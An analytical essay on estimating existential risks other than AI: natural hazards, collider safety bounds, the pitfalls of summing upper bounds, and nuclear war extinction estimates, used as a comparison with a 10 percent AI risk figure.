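Evidence from other species largely avoids this problem, since whether another mammal species went extinct had little bearing on whether humans would develop science. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or 0.018 percent per century for a single species. This rate is well below the bounds from the 200,000-year record, though slightly above the tightest bound from the genus *Homo*. The median species in the human lineage lasted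 about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which implies a risk of about 0.007 percent per century if the hazard rate is constant.

We can also estimate the natural risks one at a time. The table below lists some of the intervals the same team collected, and the last column converts them.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
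| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in a million |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

These are the chances that the events happen, not that they kill everyone. Even if every event in the last four rows did kill everyone, together they would pose a risk of about 0.002 percent per century, less than a fifth of the tightest bound. Some other published figures are lower. Baum cites an annual chance of 3 in a billion for stellar explosions that threaten Earth, or about 1 in 3 million per century, and Boslough's figure for an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is 1 in a million per century. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes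 that extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely, and that the data on these threats are better than the data on human-made ones.

Large eruptions are much more frequent. A 2018 analysis by Rougier and colleagues put them 17,000 years apart, compared with 1.1 million years in an older estimate. That rate, 1 in 17,000 per year, is about five times the 1-in-10 bound for modern humans. It is slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' loosest bound of 1 in 14,000 per year, although they describe it as exceeding that bound.

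Our species has lived through these eruptions. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, there would have been about twelve in 200,000 years. If each had carried an 18 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 9 percent chance of surviving them all. The average eruption of this kind therefore probably carries less than an 18 percent chance of extinction.

The largest eruption of the past two million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers thought it had nearly wiped humans out, and early climate models suggested global cooling of 8 to 17°C. Later modelling found cooling of less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists have found signs that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

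Estimating the risk from each hazard separately also lets us assess the present century, while the survival record gives only a long-run average. For example, astronomers have found more than 90 percent of the large near-Earth objects, and none of them is on course to hit us. But a list of known hazards can't include undiscovered ones, so the survival bound remains useful as a check on what the list might be missing.

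### Civilisation has no such record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their bound only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. If a risk's rate has changed, the same calculation bounds only the average rate over the whole period. For a danger that appeared with farming and towns 10,000 years ago, the record of survival would be only a twentieth as long, so the 1-in-10 bound would be about 2.3 percent per century.

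Baum's main criticism is that the way people live has changed too much for us to infer much about modern civilisation from ancient survival. Solar storms are the clearest example. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of how often a storm that size occurs range from once a century to once every 500 years. At those rates, humans have lived through at least 400 of them, nearly all without harm. A similar storm today could damage power grids and satellites. Studies have put the cost as high as trillions of dollars, with recovery taking several years. The studies do not suggest civilisation would collapse, but Baum notes that nobody has studied that possibility explicitly.

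An asteroid too small to matter in the Stone Age could also be dangerous now, because a government could mistake its explosion for a nuclear attack and start a nuclear war. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space led to some kind of military reaction. Mani, Erwin and Johnson argue more broadly in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the risks from natural events have grown as societies have become more complex.

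How much this matters for existential risk depends on whether civilisation would recover. Baum weights a collapse relative to extinction, from 0 if it hardly matters in the long run to 1 if it is just as bad. Suppose, for illustration, that natural causes had a 1 percent chance per century of causing a collapse, and that a collapse had a weight of 0.1. That chance would count as much as a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, almost as large as the 0.12 percent bound. Bostrom and Ord think survivors would very probably recover, which implies a low weight, while Baum considers the question open. But for natural causes to match a 10 percent AI risk through collapse, a collapse would have to be both quite likely and very hard to recover from.

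### Natural pandemics

Natural pandemics are the hardest case for the survival argument. Thousands of years ago, a lethal disease might have killed one isolated group without spreading further, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find. Today the same disease could spread around the world. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that earlier analyses ignored both the selection bias in historical data and the way the risk changes over time. Very large pandemics are rare in the record, but Manheim thinks the risk is much less certain than those analyses implied.

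Some changes have made us safer. Ord mentions germ theory, antibiotics, quarantine and the fact that people now live in many more places. Evolution also favours germs that spread, and killing the host helps a germ only if doing so helps the germ spread.

Ord accepts that the overall effect is unclear and that this weakens the argument from survival. But the size of the change matters as well as its direction. In *The Precipice*, he says that raising the risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 percent per century would take at least a twentyfold increase, which seems unlikely (quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, an essay critical of his views on biological risk). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a similar calculation for a claim that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. For this to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, or by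 870 if the tightest bound is right.

This comparison is a useful test of forecasts based on statistical trends. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* reports a calculation that a pandemic capable of killing all humans is statistically likely within the next 12,000 years. The researchers did not include it in their published paper. If "likely" means an even chance and the rate had been constant, humanity would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting 200,000 years. Either the risk has risen greatly, or the trend doesn't hold for the most extreme pandemics. Such models are disputed even for smaller events. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024) argues that modelling in a Bioworks report gives unrealistically high probabilities for the deadliest outbreaks.

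Experts have also estimated the risk directly. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the median answer in the 2008 Oxford survey was a 5 percent chance of a natural pandemic that kills more than a billion people by 2100, and a 0.05 percent chance of one that causes extinction. The extinction figure is below the 0.12 percent bound, but about four times the bound from the genus *Homo*. Anyone who accepts both the survey estimate and the longer record must also believe that modern life has made natural pandemics considerably more dangerous.

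### New technologies

For dangers that did not exist until recently, the survival record is too short to be of much help. Baum estimates the yearly chance of an event that has not happened in *n* years with the formula 1/(3*n*). For 200,000 years of natural hazards, it gives about 1.7 in a million. For nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when Baum was writing, it gives about 0.4 percent per year, or 35 percent over a century. The nuclear estimate is high only because the record is short, and the formula would give the same result for any other invention of 1945.

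A better estimate needs evidence about the technology itself. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough example based on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would put the risk of extinction that year at 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest annual bound for all natural causes. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and few years have been as dangerous as 1962.

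## Does a sum of upper bounds measure the total risk?

An upper bound on a risk is a value that the risk probably doesn't exceed, but the risk itself may be far smaller, or zero. Readers can easily forget this when several bounds are listed and added up. The clearest example is in particle physics, where researchers have published very low bounds on the chance that a new collider would destroy the Earth. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that these figures were not estimates of the risk, and that even as bounds they were less reassuring than they looked.

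### Bounds from natural collisions

The experiment was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how questions about its safety spread through the media in 1999, shortly before it was due to start. The main worry was that it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract a nucleus, absorb it and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

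*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) gives theoretical reasons to doubt every condition that this scenario needs. It also uses evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years. If *N* similar collisions have already happened without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much above 1/*N*. Multiplying 1/*N* by the number of planned collisions gives an upper bound on the risk from the whole experiment.

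The method works best for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues cite a calculation that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened in the region of space and time whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the bound on its chance of triggering vacuum decay in that time is 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

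For strangelets, the natural collisions are a poorer match for RHIC's. Iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, but RHIC collides gold, and at higher energies, so the bound depends on which lunar collisions count as similar. By Kent's account, the review's bounds for ten years of running range from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that the Moon gives no bound if only collisions involving gold at RHIC's energies count.

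Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found another gap. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in its next collision, whereas one made at RHIC, where two beams meet head-on, could be almost at rest and survive. So they looked at collisions between cosmic rays in space, which can also produce slow strangelets. These would drift into the gas that forms stars, and a star that turned into strange matter would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below about 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or 2 in a billion per year of running.

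Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as the bound, running it for that long would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The bound implies only that an early disaster is unlikely. Jaffe and colleagues also note a loophole in the bound. A strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second would never reach a star, but might last long enough to do harm at RHIC.

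These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. They come from the absence of something we would expect to see if the risk were higher, and Kent stresses that all the evidence is consistent with a risk of zero. If current physics is right, zero is the correct value. An estimate would have to include how likely strangelets are to exist and to form, which neither team tried to quantify.

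### How strong a bound has to be

The first version of the review said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors withdrew that judgement after Kent objected, and refined their figures. In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses at what went wrong. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets would have landed on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets is one, and the Moon's chance of survival is 37 percent.

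All the published lunar bounds are set at the risk for which the expected number of strangelets is one, so the Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a risk as large as the bound. For 95 percent confidence, the expected number would have to be three, which makes each bound three times as high.

Kent tests a bound by supposing that the risk equals it and asking whether we would still go ahead. Dar and colleagues' figure of 2 in 100 million over ten years, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, gives 120 expected deaths. The review's weakest bound gives 60,000. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but Kent replies that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. British rules for nuclear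 waste allow a risk of about one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. To be equally strict about a disaster that kills everyone, we would have to limit the risk to no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, even before counting future generations.

A risk can be too high to justify an experiment and still be too small to matter in a total. The weakest bound for RHIC, 1 in 100,000, may be far too high to justify switching on the machine, but it is one ten-thousandth of a 10 percent risk from AI. If the bound holds, leaving RHIC out does not noticeably change the total.

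### Adding bounds, means and medians

Suppose someone lists ten independent risks and is unsure how large each one is. The uncertainty about each risk is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The true value therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the median. The upper bound for each risk is its 95th percentile, 1 in 1,000.

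Each risk then has a median of about 1 in 44,000 and a mean of about 1 in 3,100. The table gives the totals for the ten risks, both with this uncertainty and with a much narrower one that has the same bounds.

| | Standard deviation of a factor of 10 | Standard deviation of a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten bounds | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Sum of the ten means | 0.32 percent | 0.41 percent |
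| Sum of the ten medians | 0.023 percent | 0.32 percent |
| Confidence that the true total is below 1 percent | about 95 percent | over 99.9 percent |

With the wide uncertainty, the sum of the bounds is three times the sum of the means and more than forty times the sum of the medians. All three sums come from the same beliefs about each risk, so only one can be the right probability to compare with an estimate for AI.

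The total risk is the sum of the means. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) shows why with a chemical that has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of carrying a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer per year of exposure. The mean risk from a year of exposure is 1 in 20,000, and the median is zero. For a person exposed to ten such chemicals, the medians still add up to zero, although there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the chemicals is dangerous. Adding the means gives the correct total of 1 in 2,000.

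The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, whatever the shape of the uncertainty and whether or not the errors are related, though the total risk still needs the small correction for catastrophes that coincide. Medians don't generally add this way, because a median marks only the halfway point and doesn't reflect how high the values above it are. In the example with wide uncertainty, the median of the true total is about 0.13 percent, more than five times the sum of the medians, because among ten uncertain risks one or two usually turn out to be much larger than their medians.

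In that example, each risk has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding its upper bound of 1 in 1,000, but those cases account for about three quarters of its mean. A 95 percent bound can therefore be correct and still give little information about the values that contribute most to the expected risk.

Our confidence in the sum of the bounds depends on the shape of each risk's uncertainty and on how the errors are related. Each bound has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so if the errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten is too low. The total may still stay below 1 percent, because the other risks usually fall well short of their bounds. With the wide uncertainty, these effects roughly cancel, and we can be about as confident in the sum as in each bound. With the narrow uncertainty, one risk is very unlikely to exceed its bound by enough to offset the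 shortfall in the other nine, so the sum is much too high for a 95 percent bound on the total. If we know nothing about the shapes or about how the errors are related, ten 95 percent bounds guarantee only 50 percent confidence in their sum.

Regulators of toxic chemicals face the same problem when they add upper bounds on the risks from several chemicals. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) says that adding bounds of equal confidence does not generally produce a meaningful confidence bound on the total, and recommends simulation instead. In the four case studies in Cogliano's *Plausible Upper Bounds* (1997), the true total became less likely to reach the sum of the bounds as the number of carcinogens grew, but the sum wasn't misleading about the overall size of the risk, and an analyst could adjust it downwards.

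Lists of existential risks often combine upper bounds for some hazards with best guesses for others. *Aggregation*, a chapter of the National Research Council's report, calls it illogical to describe such a mixture as an upper bound, especially when the best guesses are for the most uncertain items. For example, adding someone's point estimate for engineered pandemics to a bound on natural risk based on how long humanity has survived gives a total that is neither an upper bound nor a best guess.

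### Large bounds and missing mechanisms

A loose upper bound can look like a sizeable risk. Bounds are often loose because nobody has studied the hazard much, or because the analyst made a cautious choice at every step. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that if a risk is the product of five factors and an analyst doubles each for safety, the result is 32 times too high. Uneven caution can also reverse a ranking. In one of their examples, chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the analyst overstates A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A.

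The same could happen in a comparison with AI. If the upper bounds on the non-AI risks added up to 10 percent, the risks themselves could match a 10 percent estimate for AI, but they could also total much less. A sum of upper bounds can show that a total is small, but never that it is large. If the bounds added up to 1 percent and were correct, the listed risks would total at most 1 percent, far below the estimate for AI.

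A sum can also include the same bound several times. The bound of 0.12 percent per century inferred from humanity's survival covers all natural risks together. Assigning it separately to asteroids, eruptions, supernovae and seven other natural hazards would give a total of 1.2 percent, ten times the bound on their combined risk.

The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of a known mechanism as proof that a risk is negligible. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but he left out radioactive heating because nobody knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Physicists made both errors in their own field, and at Castle Bravo they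 knew that lives were at stake.

Experts can disagree widely about a risk when no one knows a mechanism for it. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 20 physicists how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay, assuming that our vacuum can decay at all. Eleven answered 0 percent. Some of them argued that the violent early universe, or some natural event since, would already have triggered it. Five answered 90 percent or more, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow.

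The median answer was therefore zero. The paper reports a mean of 18.8 percent, but the individual answers it describes would put the mean above 25 percent. Neither number estimates the risk for this century, since the question set no limit on technology, and Stone and colleagues call any near-term risk vanishingly small. Each of the eleven zeros can be a literal probability only if the physicist who gave it was certain of the argument behind it.

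### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this last point into a formula. When a safety report concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The probability we want is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

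The vertical bar means "given that". The first product covers cases where the argument is sound, and the second covers cases where it has a serious flaw. The report gives only P(*X* | *A*).

Suppose the argument looks solid, so we give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and suppose the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed. The second product is then one in a million, and the total is 1.001 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so recalculating the one in a billion more precisely would barely change the total.

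A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Studies of hospital drug charts found wrong doses in 1 to 2 percent of cases. Dar and colleagues' argument about supernovae has around 30 steps, and if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. None of these figures measures how often physicists get safety reports wrong, but a rate as low as one in a billion would be hard to believe.

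Extra uncertainty can lower a moderate probability as easily as raise it, but it can lower a probability of one in a billion by at most one in a billion. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) makes the same point about an event whose stated probability is exactly zero, since any doubt about that figure can only raise it.

A better reply is that a flawed argument does not make the disaster likely. If physicists discovered a mistake in the lunar calculation, strangelets would be no more likely to exist than before. Jaffe and colleagues similarly say that the assumptions critics used to undo their bounds would not make it any easier for RHIC to produce a dangerous strangelet. So P(*X* | not *A*) could also be tiny. The table changes only this number, keeping the report's figure of one in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

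| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The overall figure varies by a factor of 100,000, and we can't tell from the safety report which row to use. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea of the right value. They argue that for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine at CERN near Geneva, putting the value below 0.15 percent without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

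There is such an argument for strangelets, because even if the cosmic-ray evidence were worthless, several separate and unlikely conditions would all have to hold for them to cause a disaster. The reply has less force for a hazard like a pandemic or a nuclear war, which we have already seen on a smaller scale. If an argument that such a hazard couldn't kill everyone were wrong, there would be a plausible way for it to do so.

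The correction matters little for the comparison with AI. An extra one in a million on each of ten small risks adds 0.001 percentage points to the total. To add a full percentage point, ten safety arguments would each need something like a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed and, if flawed, a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. The formula also hardly changes large estimates. In Ord and colleagues' example, an estimate rises from 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

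### What a useful bound needs

A hidden flaw is less likely to undermine a conclusion when several arguments support it for different reasons. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built their safety case for the LHC this way. Any microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have become trapped in the Earth long ago. If that reasoning failed too, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, yet astronomers see white dwarfs billions of years old. If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. Real arguments share some of their physics, so the true figure would be higher.

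A bound is also stronger when physicists have tested the mechanism it depends on, or at least worked it out in detail. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that setting off one kind of vacuum decay would require about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, assuming that the Standard Model of particle physics holds at energies far beyond any experiment. A collision between a few particles is extremely unlikely to produce that many, however energetic it is. This explains why cosmic rays have done no harm, and why colliders of the present kind won't either.

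The same calculation also shows the limits of evidence from natural collisions. Strumia argues that cosmic rays have probably collided tens of orders of magnitude more often than earlier estimates assumed, because many collisions happen near the objects that accelerate them. But collisions of many such particles at once have never occurred in nature. Strumia speculates that a futuristic collider might produce them, and even an enormous number of harmless two-particle collisions would not be evidence that such a machine is safe.

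Finally, each bound has to be low enough that the total stays small even when the list is long. If each remaining risk has a valid upper bound of one in a million per century, a thousand of them add up to at most 0.1 percent. If each bound is 1 in 1,000, a hundred risks could add up to 10 percent. Anyone can also raise the total by dividing one hazard into ten and giving each part the original bound.

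## How large are the human-made risks other than AI?

Nuclear weapons are about eighty years old and genetic engineering is younger, so humanity's long survival is little evidence of how dangerous either is. Researchers instead estimate the probability of each step from a war or an outbreak to extinction or a collapse without recovery, given the steps before it, and multiply these probabilities together. One very unlikely step therefore keeps the total small. For nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, that step is usually the last one, because it is much easier to see how each could kill billions of people than how it could kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to rebuild.

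### Nuclear war

Nuclear explosions alone could not kill everyone. Suh estimated in 2023 that the largest area any country could destroy in a first strike was 65,300 square kilometres, about 3.4 percent of the world's urban land. The wider danger is nuclear winter, in which burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere. The soot could block sunlight for years, cooling the land and ruining harvests even in countries that took no part in the war.

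The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, follows this chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The committee found the greatest uncertainty near the start of the chain, in the fires and their smoke, and at the end, in human behaviour. Nobody knows, for example, how well a modern city would burn after a blast had turned much of it to rubble. Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads.

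Estimates of the death toll vary greatly. Xia and colleagues (2022) calculated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted much less soot and milder effects. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks on the EA Forum, compared the soot estimates behind the two views and found that they differ by a factor of nearly 70 per kiloton of explosive. Scientists are still divided, as Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

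Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Grilo reads Xia and colleagues' data as showing that Australia would produce more food than usual in the second year of a severe nuclear winter. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord says he didn't put the nuclear risk higher partly because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction. He also knew of no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century is therefore largely an allowance for what we might have missed. A commenter in the discussion *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the direct risk of extinction by 2100 well below that, but adds that future nuclear weapons, bioweapons and drone swarms might together cause extinction even if none could alone.

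Ord thought in 2024 that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote his book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, was about to expire. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn. He also expected stockpiles to start growing.

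Events have largely proved him right. New START ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026 and, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), expects the long decline in that total to reverse in the coming years. The number available for use has already begun to rise. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts it at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

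Diplomacy hasn't stopped entirely. In November 2026 the United States wanted a three-way treaty with Russia and China, but China resisted, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). The three countries were due to discuss reducing nuclear risks in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

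The world still has less than a fifth of the 70,000 or more nuclear warheads it had in the 1980s. More warheads and fewer treaties make a nuclear war more likely or larger, but they do much less to explain how such a war could leave no survivors.

### Extending the record of past wars

Grilo thinks estimates like Ord's are far too high. In the discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, he defends a figure of about 6 in a trillion for the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war, or 6 in 10 billion per century. It combines two separate estimates. The first is the product of three numbers:

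- 1.31 percent, the yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, which Grilo derived from a forecasting site's estimate of 29 percent by 2050
- 4.22 percent, the chance that world food production would then fall too low to feed everyone, from a simulation of the number of explosions and the soot they produce
- one in a million, the chance that such a shortage would cause extinction.

The first estimate is about 5.5 in 10 billion per year, and the second, from deaths in past wars, is about 6 in 100 trillion. Grilo combines them with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. Someone who found both estimates equally credible should instead take the ordinary average, because an overall probability is the mean of the possible probabilities, weighted by how credible each one is. That would give 2.8 in 10 billion, which is 47 times Grilo's figure but still tiny.

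The one-in-a-million figure matters more. It comes from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years, which implies roughly a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in any given year. A commenter objected that the calculation needs the chance of extinction during a global famine, not in an ordinary year. Grilo replied that only a severe food shortage would put humans in the position of a typical mammal. This analogy provides no evidence about nuclear winter. Luke Oman, who has modelled nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a very heavy load of soot. Oman's higher guess would raise Grilo's first estimate to about 1 in 180,000 per century, still far below Ord's 1 in 1,000.

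The second estimate depends on extending a curve well beyond the data. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo took yearly combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world's population, selected the worst tenth of the years, and fitted 111 standard types of curve to them. In the worst year, combatant deaths amounted to 0.15 percent of the population. If combatants make up half of all deaths, extinction would require that share to reach 50 percent, more than 300 times as high. The curves nearly coincide within the range of the data but diverge beyond it.

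| Curve | Data | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of 102 curves with nearly equal fits | Worst tenth of years, 1816 to 2014 | 15.7 percent |
| Power law | Worst tenth of years, 1816 to 2014 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Median of the 100 best fits | Worst tenth of years, 1816 to 2014 | 6 in 100 trillion |
| Generalised Pareto (a power law that can bend or stop) | Worst tenth of years, 1816 to 2014 | 0 |
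| Power law | Worst 48 percent of years, 1400 to 2000 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Power law | Worst 32 years, 1400 to 2000 | 9 in a trillion |

The highest result, 15.7 percent per year, is clearly wrong, because at that rate humanity would have had less than a 1 in 500 trillion chance of surviving from 1816 to 2014. The power law, under which wars ten times as deadly are always rarer by the same factor, is consistent with humanity's survival over those two centuries. It also matches the researcher Stephen Clare's estimate of about a 1 percent chance of an extinction-level war this century.

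Even a 1 percent chance that the power law is right implies a yearly risk of at least 1 in 820,000. That is about 20 million times Grilo's median, which does not reflect this possibility.

Grilo has a good reason to distrust the power law, because it has no upper limit and a war cannot kill more people than exist. Natural hazards have similar limits, and *Power-law distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) notes that the size of the system usually caps the largest events. But for war the system is all of humanity, so this limit doesn't show that wars become rarer than the power law predicts before they reach the scale of extinction. A better reason to expect this is that wars need armies and governments. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours has pointed out that the fighting would be unlikely to continue once 90 percent of people were dead.

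Grilo ran a second analysis in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), using data from 1400 to 2000 that include civilians. It produced the results in the last two rows of the table. Grilo prefers the result based on the worst 32 years, because the deadliest years should be most informative about extinction.

However, most of those 32 years probably come from one war, so they are not 32 independent pieces of evidence. The deadliest belong to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, and the worst thirty or so all have death tolls between 0.6 and 1 percent of the world's population. The ranking also depends on how Peter Brecke, who collected the data, corrected for missing records, and he called that correction little better than a wild guess. Without it, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

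Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* counts wars, famines and epidemics together, which gives a much higher estimate. Disasters that kill at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade have happened about twice a century since 1500. Their frequency is inversely proportional to the death toll, so one that kills 10 percent should happen about once in five centuries. Extending the rule to 100 percent gives one extinction every 5,000 years, or a risk of about 2 percent per century. Our species could hardly have lasted 200,000 years at that rate, but the five centuries of data don't rule the rate out.

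None of these records includes a war with more than two nuclear explosions. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, told Grilo that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science", and Grilo accepts that the estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The records give us reason to doubt that wars readily escalate to extinction, but we can't use them to determine whether the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a trillion.

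Commenters also questioned whether anyone could justify a figure as low as 6 in a trillion. One argued that a 10 percent chance of the true yearly risk exceeding 1 in 100,000 is enough to make the overall probability at least 1 in a million. Grilo answered that a hard problem makes an estimate more uncertain, not necessarily higher, and that the model would have to leave out 99.9998 percent of the risk for the superforecasters to be right. The commenter did not find an omission that large surprising. When a model gives a very small risk, nearly all of the actual risk can come from the chance that the model is wrong, as with the collider safety reports.

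### Survivors, shelters and recovery

The best support for low estimates comes from considering how many people would survive. In a study for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people. She judged extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third, in which a nuclear winter combined with biological weapons leaves only 800,000 survivors. They could live on stored food while they learned to farm or fish. She thinks that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, and that 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth.

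Humanity is more likely to survive a catastrophe if the survivors are scattered in many groups. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez notes that this assumes the groups' fates are independent. If there were also a 5 percent chance of something that would kill every group, such as a disease that persisted everywhere, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 percent, however many groups there were.

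Having many survivors and plenty of supplies might also help less than it seems. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them already know how to live without industry.

People could also survive on remote islands or in shelters. A disease that infects only humans dies out once it has no hosts left, and people in a well-stocked shelter could then leave. Rodriguez expects the worst of a nuclear winter to last a decade at most. Shelters would help much less against a hazard that stays in the environment or an enemy who keeps looking for survivors.

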